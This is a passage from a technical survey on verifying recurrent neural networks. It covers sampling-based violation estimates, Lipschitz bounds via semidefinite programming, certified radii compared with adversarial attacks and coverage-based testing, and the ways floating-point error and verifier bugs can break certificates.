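The 8 × 8 result is the most informative. The policies had performed well in training, yet about one in eight accepted hidden states led to a violation. The samples are uniform over the space of hidden states and do not reflect how often the policy produces each one, so this figure does not mean that one run in eight ends in a collision. In the last three rows the error margin is larger than the estimate, so the results are consistent with no violations. For the 16 × 16 grid, more sampling would help little, since the classifier's error rate contributes 1.64 points of the 2.61-point margin. If that error rate also applied to the uniform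 samples, up to about an eighth of the accepted states could be infeasible.

For two agents, RNN-ProVe checks each policy separately and reports the higher failure rate. This keeps the computation simple but does not give the probability that the team fails. If each agent failed to push 1.73% of the time, at least one could fail in up to 3.46% of cases.

The last column of the table comes from POPQORN's linear bounds, which Marzari and Marchesini adapted to measure the volume of violating hidden states. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every row, excluding classifier training. The close agreement on the first two grids suggests that sampling estimates the volume accurately, but it is little evidence that the classifier is right, because both methods use the same one. Only the 4 × 4 grid allowed a check of the classifier, because the researchers could determine feasibility exactly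 there. With exact feasibility, the linear bounds gave 1.44%, almost the same as with the classifier.

The method does not replace a sound verifier when a single violation would be unacceptable, because it may miss very rare violations. The required sample grows with $1/\varepsilon_s^2$, so halving the sampling error $\varepsilon_s$ takes four times as many hidden states. For now, the method also handles only discrete states, actions and observations.

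### A Lipschitz bound from a semidefinite program

Control engineers often need a single number for how sensitive a network is to its input. A Lipschitz constant $L$ provides one, since the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes such a constant for simple RNNs over a fixed number of steps. The input includes the initial hidden state, because some controllers restart their network often and may start it with the wrong state.

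A single unit with one step shows how the method works. Let $h_1 = \tanh(0.5h_0 + x_1)$, and write Δ for the difference between two runs, so the input to tanh differs by $\Delta v = 0.5\Delta h_0 + \Delta x_1$. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1. Hence $\Delta h_1$ has the same sign as $\Delta v$ and is no larger, which gives

$$\Delta h_1(\Delta v - \Delta h_1) \ge 0$$

The method looks for the smallest $L^2$, together with some multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, for which

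$$\Delta h_1^2 - L^2(\Delta x_1^2 + \Delta h_0^2) + 2\lambda\,\Delta h_1(\Delta v - \Delta h_1) \le 0$$

holds for all values of the three differences. In the real network the last term is never negative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive. That is exactly the Lipschitz condition. With $\lambda = 1$, the left side becomes

$$\Delta v^2 - (\Delta h_1 - \Delta v)^2 - L^2(\Delta x_1^2 + \Delta h_0^2)$$

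$\Delta v^2$ is at most $(1 + 0.5^2)(\Delta x_1^2 + \Delta h_0^2)$, so $L^2 = 1.25$ is enough, which gives $L \approx 1.118$. No smaller value would be valid, because tanh has a slope of 1 at zero.

A quadratic expression like this is never positive if and only if its matrix of coefficients has no positive eigenvalue. An optimisation problem with this kind of matrix condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can solve to optimality. For a longer sequence, the program has one multiplier for every unit at every step. With $m$ inputs, $n$ units and $N$ steps, the matrix has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows, which is 3,532 for three inputs, 32 units and 100 steps.

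Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 tanh networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. They compared each bound with the largest sensitivity a gradient search found. The bound was less than 1% higher for a single step and about 30% higher for long sequences. Testing ten million random pairs of inputs understated the networks' sensitivity, giving much lower estimates than the gradient search. Restricting the inputs to their normal range tightened the bound by only 1.1% on average, because tanh is steepest near zero, inside that range.

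The estimates fell over roughly the first ten steps and then levelled off. A one-unit network behaves the same way if its input weight is small. With an input weight of 0.25 and a recurrent weight of 0.5, $L$ is 0.559 after one step, mostly because of the initial state, and approaches 0.289 as that state's influence fades.

Each program bounds only the output at the last step. To bound every output in a 100-step run, the researchers have to solve 100 programs and take the largest result.

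### Which bounds hold at every length

A bound computed for 100 steps does not apply to 101. A tanh network is guaranteed a bound at every length if its recurrent matrix has a spectral norm $\|W_h\|_2$ below 1, meaning that the matrix shortens every vector. Any difference between two hidden states then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained their networks with a penalty that pushed the norm below 1.

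In the one-unit example with an input weight of 1 and recurrent weight $w$, the bound after $N$ steps satisfies

$$L_N^2 = 1 + w^2 L_{N-1}^2, \qquad L_0 = 1$$

The bound on output change per unit of input change depends on the recurrent weight $w$. For $w = 0.5$, it never exceeds 1.155. For $w = 1$, it grows as $\sqrt{N+1}$ over $N$ steps, and for $w = 2$, it reaches 1,182 after ten steps. This last value is correct near zero but useless for larger changes. For an input change of 0.01, it gives an output bound of about 11.8, although a tanh output can never change by more than 2.

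The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A matrix with 2 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere has norm 2, yet the network's initial state has no effect after two steps. The condition also limits the network's memory. With a norm of 0.9, at most about 0.5% of an initial difference between hidden states remains after 50 steps.

Even a valid bound may be too loose to certify anything, for three reasons:

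- The slope condition treats each unit separately. If two units both compute $\tanh(x)$ and the output is their difference, the output is always zero. The program allows one unit a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0, so its bound is at least 1.
- $L$ multiplies the Euclidean length of the whole change. If each of 100 inputs can move by 0.01, that length is 0.1, and the one-unit network with $w = 0.5$ has a bound of about 0.115. Adding up the effects step by step gives at most 0.02.
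- A Lipschitz constant contains no information about direction. In the cart example, the controller's first action changes by at most 0.8 times the change in position. Combining this number with the cart's own motion gives a factor of 1.8 for the next position, as with intervals, although the true factor is 0.2. Bounding the whole loop as one network would still give at least 1, because the slope condition allows neither unit to respond.

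## Certified radii beside attacks and tests

When a verifier cannot certify an input, either the network is fragile there or the bounds are too loose. An attack can help tell which by searching for a small change that alters the classification. The size of any such change it finds is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and a certified radius is a lower limit.

### Two limits for one input

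The two-unit network from the earlier sections assigns the input (1, 0) to class A, and linear bounds certify a radius of 0.15. An attack that lowers only $x_2$ changes the class once $x_2$ has fallen by more than 0.42. The smallest change that alters the class therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.42, and the attack distance is 2.8 times the certified radius.

This network is small enough to solve exactly, and the true limit is 0.21. The certified radius of 0.15 is therefore too low by a factor of 1.4, and the attack distance of 0.42 is too high by a factor of 2. These factors can't be worked out from the radius and the attack distance alone, because another network could have the same two values and a true limit close to either one.

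Finding the cause of a gap requires tightening the bounds or strengthening the attack. Splitting $s_2$ raises the certified radius to 0.21, so the first bounds were loose. Raising $x_1$ to 1.22 also changes the class, so the first attack was weak. Lin and Hong illustrate a loose bound with a made-up example in which the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the certificate fails. After one split, the bounds are 0.23 against 0.19 in one branch and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, which proves that the input was robust even though the first certificate failed.

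### POPQORN and an attack on the same twelve networks

Ko and colleagues adapted Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack to sequences and compared its results with POPQORN's certified radii. The adapted attack prioritizes finding any change that succeeds, then tries to make it smaller. It measures distance as the largest change to any one frame, as the certified radius does.

They also computed CLEVER scores, which estimate the smallest harmful change without proving anything. The score is the margin between two classes divided by the sum, over the frames, of estimates of how steeply that margin can change nearby. In the two-unit network, the steepest slopes are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the score would be $0.42/3 = 0.14$. This is a valid lower limit when the slopes are exact, but in practice they are estimated, and underestimating them makes the score too large.

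The table gives the averages for handwritten digits when every pixel may change by up to ρ. "4 × 32" means four frames and 32 hidden units.

| Network | Certified radius | CLEVER | Attack distance | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN 4 × 32 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| RNN 4 × 64 | 0.0219 | 0.1099 | 0.2957 | 13.5 |
| RNN 4 × 128 | 0.0243 | 0.1405 | 0.3537 | 14.6 |
| RNN 7 × 32 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
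| RNN 7 × 64 | 0.0131 | 0.1013 | 0.2660 | 20.3 |
| RNN 14 × 32 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| RNN 14 × 64 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 37.6 |
| LSTM 4 × 32 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| LSTM 4 × 64 | 0.0218 | 0.1032 | 0.2893 | 13.3 |
| LSTM 4 × 128 | 0.0218 | 0.1227 | 0.3303 | 15.2 |
| LSTM 7 × 32 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| LSTM 14 × 32 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

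The ratio depends much more on sequence length than on network width. For simple RNNs with 32 units, it rises from 13.5 at 4 frames to 34.8 at 14 frames, but quadrupling the width to 128 units at 4 frames raises it only to 14.6. These are ratios of averages, and individual images vary a lot. For the first network in the table, the standard deviation of the attack distance is about half the average.

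The gaps are smaller when ρ limits the Euclidean length of the change to each frame, and smaller again when it limits the sum of the absolute changes:

| Network | Euclidean: certified | CLEVER | Attack | Ratio | Sum: certified | CLEVER | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN 4 × 32 | 0.2026 | 0.8860 | 1.3768 | 6.8 | 1.0551 | 5.0033 | 5.1592 | 4.9 |
| RNN 4 × 64 | 0.2487 | 1.2006 | 1.7072 | 6.9 | 1.3199 | 6.4128 | 6.9347 | 5.3 |
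| RNN 4 × 128 | 0.2818 | 1.4698 | 2.1666 | 7.7 | 1.4362 | 7.7504 | 8.8906 | 6.2 |
| RNN 7 × 32 | 0.1045 | 0.6846 | 1.0300 | 9.9 | 0.4492 | 3.2046 | 2.9425 | 6.6 |
| RNN 7 × 64 | 0.1113 | 0.8121 | 1.1454 | 10.3 | 0.4499 | 3.5476 | 3.4262 | 7.6 |
| RNN 14 × 32 | 0.0493 | 0.5074 | 0.7577 | 15.4 | 0.1459 | 1.9323 | 1.6339 | 11.2 |
| RNN 14 × 64 | 0.0526 | 0.6864 | 0.9278 | 17.6 | 0.1578 | 2.6018 | 2.1149 | 13.4 |
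| LSTM 4 × 32 | 0.2321 | 0.8302 | 1.3321 | 5.7 | 1.1913 | 4.6858 | 4.9689 | 4.2 |
| LSTM 4 × 64 | 0.2448 | 1.0947 | 1.6888 | 6.9 | 1.2644 | 6.0216 | 6.6931 | 5.3 |
| LSTM 4 × 128 | 0.2491 | 1.3225 | 1.9379 | 7.8 | 1.2839 | 6.8665 | 7.7319 | 6.0 |
| LSTM 7 × 32 | 0.1400 | 0.7287 | 1.0733 | 7.7 | 0.5680 | 3.2266 | 3.2309 | 5.7 |
| LSTM 14 × 32 | 0.0593 | 0.6688 | 0.9088 | 15.3 | 0.1805 | 2.4880 | 2.0035 | 11.1 |

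The Euclidean attack distance per frame also falls with length, from 1.38 at 4 frames to 0.76 at 14 for simple RNNs with 32 units. Each frame holds fewer pixels in the longer networks, so this fall does not mean that they are more fragile. If all $m$ frames change by the full amount, the total Euclidean change is $\sqrt m$ times the change per frame. The total attack distance is therefore at most 2.75 at 4 frames and 2.84 at 14, which is nearly the same. The certified total falls from 0.41 to 0.18, which again suggests looser bounds.

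### Why CLEVER does not settle the matter

The CLEVER scores in the first table lie between the certified radii and the attack distances. If the scores were accurate, POPQORN's radii would be too small by a factor of 4 to 14, and the attack distances would be too large by a factor of about 3.

The second table gives a reason to doubt the CLEVER scores. When ρ limits the sum of the changes, the average CLEVER score exceeds the average attack distance on five of the twelve networks. On the simple RNN with 14 frames and 32 units, CLEVER's average estimate of the smallest harmful change is 1.93, while the attack succeeded with an average change of 1.63. If both averages cover the same images, CLEVER must have overestimated the network's robustness on at least some of them.

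Ko and colleagues describe the CLEVER scores as similar to the attack distances. That description is fair for the sum of the changes but not for changes to every pixel, where the attack distances are 2.5 to 3.3 times as large as the scores.

### Other networks with both kinds of result

Shi and colleagues fixed the radius in advance, so their results give a range for the share of inputs that are robust at that radius, rather than a distance. GenBaB and the attack together left 14 digit images undecided, but for each LSTM they left at least 80 of the 100 difficult photographs undecided.

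A second verifier can narrow such a range. On one digit-classifying LSTM, Lin and colleagues certified a share of images 38 percentage points higher than PROVER did, so if both tools are sound, PROVER failed to certify at least that share of images even though they were robust. For text, exhaustive testing can give the true robust accuracy. In the ARC experiments, it showed that most of the gap between certified and attacked accuracy on normally trained LSTMs came from the verifier failing to certify robust inputs.

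Certified radii and attack distances from different papers should not be combined. Du and colleagues ran POPQORN on an LSTM with four frames and 32 units and obtained an average radius of 0.0093 for changes to a single frame. In the first table, a network of the same shape has a larger radius, 0.0202, for changes to all four frames, even though that requirement is harder to meet. The trained networks or the image preparation probably differed.

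Du and colleagues also used certified radii to judge defences against attacks. They trained simple RNNs to detect toxic comments, and trained some of these networks on examples generated by the gradient attacks FGSM and PGD. FGSM takes one step in the direction that increases the network's error, and PGD takes many small steps.

| Training | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0205 |
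| On FGSM examples | 0.0258 |
| On PGD examples | 0.0238 |
| On interval bounds | 0.0416 |

They conclude that training on attacks makes a network only slightly more provably robust, and that certified radii are a more reliable measure of a defence than attack success rates. The first conclusion is correct as worded, but it does not imply that the defences barely help. As with ARC, part of the gain from training on interval bounds may come from tighter bounds rather than real robustness. Attack distances for the same four networks would help separate these two effects.

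The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the radius for this task is 0.0332 for the normally trained network and 0.0428 for the network trained on interval bounds, an increase of 29% rather than 103%.

### Testing tools and coverage

Testing tools run a network on many generated inputs and measure coverage, which is how much of the network's internal behaviour those inputs exercise. The term comes from software testing, where it can mean the share of a program's lines that ran at least once. A recurrent network runs the same few lines on every input, so the tools measure coverage over its hidden states instead.

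*DeepCruiser* (2018) groups hidden states into a finite set of abstract states and records the transitions between them, much as Weiss and colleagues do when they extract automata. It then generates tests guided by coverage criteria defined on this model. The paper reports that the method was effective in improving quality and reliability when tried on a speech-to-text system. According to *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing large language models, DeepStellar and its successor Marble study the robustness of RNNs with discrete probabilistic models, which attach a probability to each transition. Probabilities estimated from sample runs describe how the network usually behaves, so they cannot certify its behaviour on every input in a set, including the rarest.

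Other tools count individual values inside the network:

- *testRNN* (2019) measures cell coverage, the share of LSTM cells whose value has exceeded a threshold at least once. It applies the same idea to the forget gate. Its sequence coverage turns the values over time into symbols and counts how many of the possible patterns have occurred.
- *RNN-Test* (2019) counts a hidden unit at a given step as covered once it has held the largest value in its vector, because the largest value often determines the prediction. It has a separate measure for LSTM memory cells.

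*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes a later version of the testRNN tool that adds a measure of how much a value changes in one step.

High coverage does not imply robustness. The two-unit network has four hidden values, $r_1$, $s_1$, $r_2$ and $s_2$. The input (1, 0) makes $r_1$ and $r_2$ the largest in their vectors, and (2, 0) makes $s_2$ the largest at the second step. No input can make $s_1$ exceed $r_1$. These two inputs therefore reach the highest possible coverage by RNN-Test's measure, but neither is near (1.22, 0), where a small change to (1, 0) alters the class.

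Coverage also depends on the tester's choices. Lowering testRNN's threshold raises cell coverage without extra tests, and merging abstract states also raises coverage in a model like DeepCruiser's. Even full coverage means only that each counted item has occurred at least once, so some combinations of items may remain untested.

Each adversarial example that these tools find gives an upper limit on the robustness radius, just as an attack distance does. The testRNN report lists the examples with their average perturbation. A tester who finds none has no upper limit to report, and lacks even the statistical guarantee that plain random sampling would give.

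### When rounding breaks a proof

A certificate can be wrong because most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while both the verifier and the network run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the nearest representable numbers are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but the answer is 1 if the subtraction comes first. A network that accepts an input when this sum exceeds 0.5 could pass verification and still reject the input on the hardware that runs it.

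*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) gives a method for using floating-point errors to construct adversarial images against verified networks. It also shows that an attacker who can change a network's weights or architecture can induce wrong results from CROWN, the method that POPQORN extends. This matters to anyone who certifies a network that someone else supplied.

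Rounding errors usually have a tiny effect on the certified radius of an ordinary network. POPQORN's binary search increases the radius until the guaranteed margin is almost zero, where a rounding error can change the result. But the margin in the two-unit example is $0.42 - 2.8\rho$, so an error of one millionth in the margin changes the radius by less than half a millionth. Publishing a slightly smaller radius would compensate for this.

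Recurrence can amplify rounding errors, as in the Turing-machine simulation, where every tape movement multiplied the error by 4. But in a linear unit with a recurrent weight of 0.5, if every step introduces an error of the same size, the accumulated error never exceeds twice that size.

The 2020 paper recommends modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantized networks, which avoid it. Some general software verifiers already analyse the program code, but they perform poorly on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several of them on 912 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. Most answers were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. One tool, CBMC, gave 492 definite answers, of which 121 were false alarms and the rest were correct, so it did not certify any unsafe network.

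### Bugs in verifiers

A programming mistake can also cause a sound method to give a false certificate. *DelBugV* (2023) describes how to settle a disagreement between two verifiers. The verifier that reports a violation must supply an input, and running the network on that input shows whether the violation is real. The other verifier is faulty if it is real, and the one that reported it is faulty otherwise. The conflicting results on the small speaker-recognition network still need this check.

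*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on problems where the property is false, so a verifier that claims to have proved it must be faulty. Its developers tested the benchmark by planting bugs in two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the input range and the intermediate bounds. The benchmark revealed this bug once the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, so a subtler bug could go undetected.

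Another planted bug dropped some of the cases that branch-and-bound creates. Suppose only $x_1$ may change in the two-unit network, and the verifier skips the branch where $s_1$ is positive. The remaining branch is safe up to a change of 0.42, so the verifier would certify a radius of 0.4, although raising $x_1$ by 0.22 changes the class.

Recurrent verifiers have their own steps that can go wrong. For example, a tool that fitted gate planes to sampled points but skipped the corrective shift would still produce plausible radii. It is unclear whether anyone has tested POPQORN, Cert-RNN or DeepPrism on problems with known counterexamples, as SoundnessBench does for other tools.

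Attacks partially check a verifier, because a successful attack inside a certified radius would prove the verifier wrong. The check is weak when certified radii are far smaller than attack distances. On the four-frame LSTM with 32 units, a bug that made all of POPQORN's radii ten times too large would raise their average only to 0.202, still below the average attack distance of 0.2546. Besides certifying more inputs, tighter bounds therefore make mistakes easier to detect.

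Mistakes can also occur when results are transferred from the program to the published table. For simple RNNs with four frames and 32 units, Du and colleagues list the same value, 0.0044, for the average radius when all frames change, its standard deviation and the running time in seconds.

### Changes the certificate leaves out

Even a correct certificate may not cover the changes that matter. Du and colleagues mainly certify changes to one frame at a time, arguing that attackers usually try to alter as little as possible. They also write that POPQORN cannot handle changes to all frames, but the radii in the tables above are for such changes.

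Sequences can also change in ways that a small radius does not cover, such as when a recording starts slightly late or a speaker talks faster. In the two-unit network, delaying (1, 0) by one step gives (0, 1), which changes both inputs by 1, nearly seven times the certified radius. The network still chooses class A with the same margin of 0.42, but the certificate does not guarantee this. To cover delays, the verifier would have to include them in the set of permitted changes, just as ARC includes deleted and repeated words.
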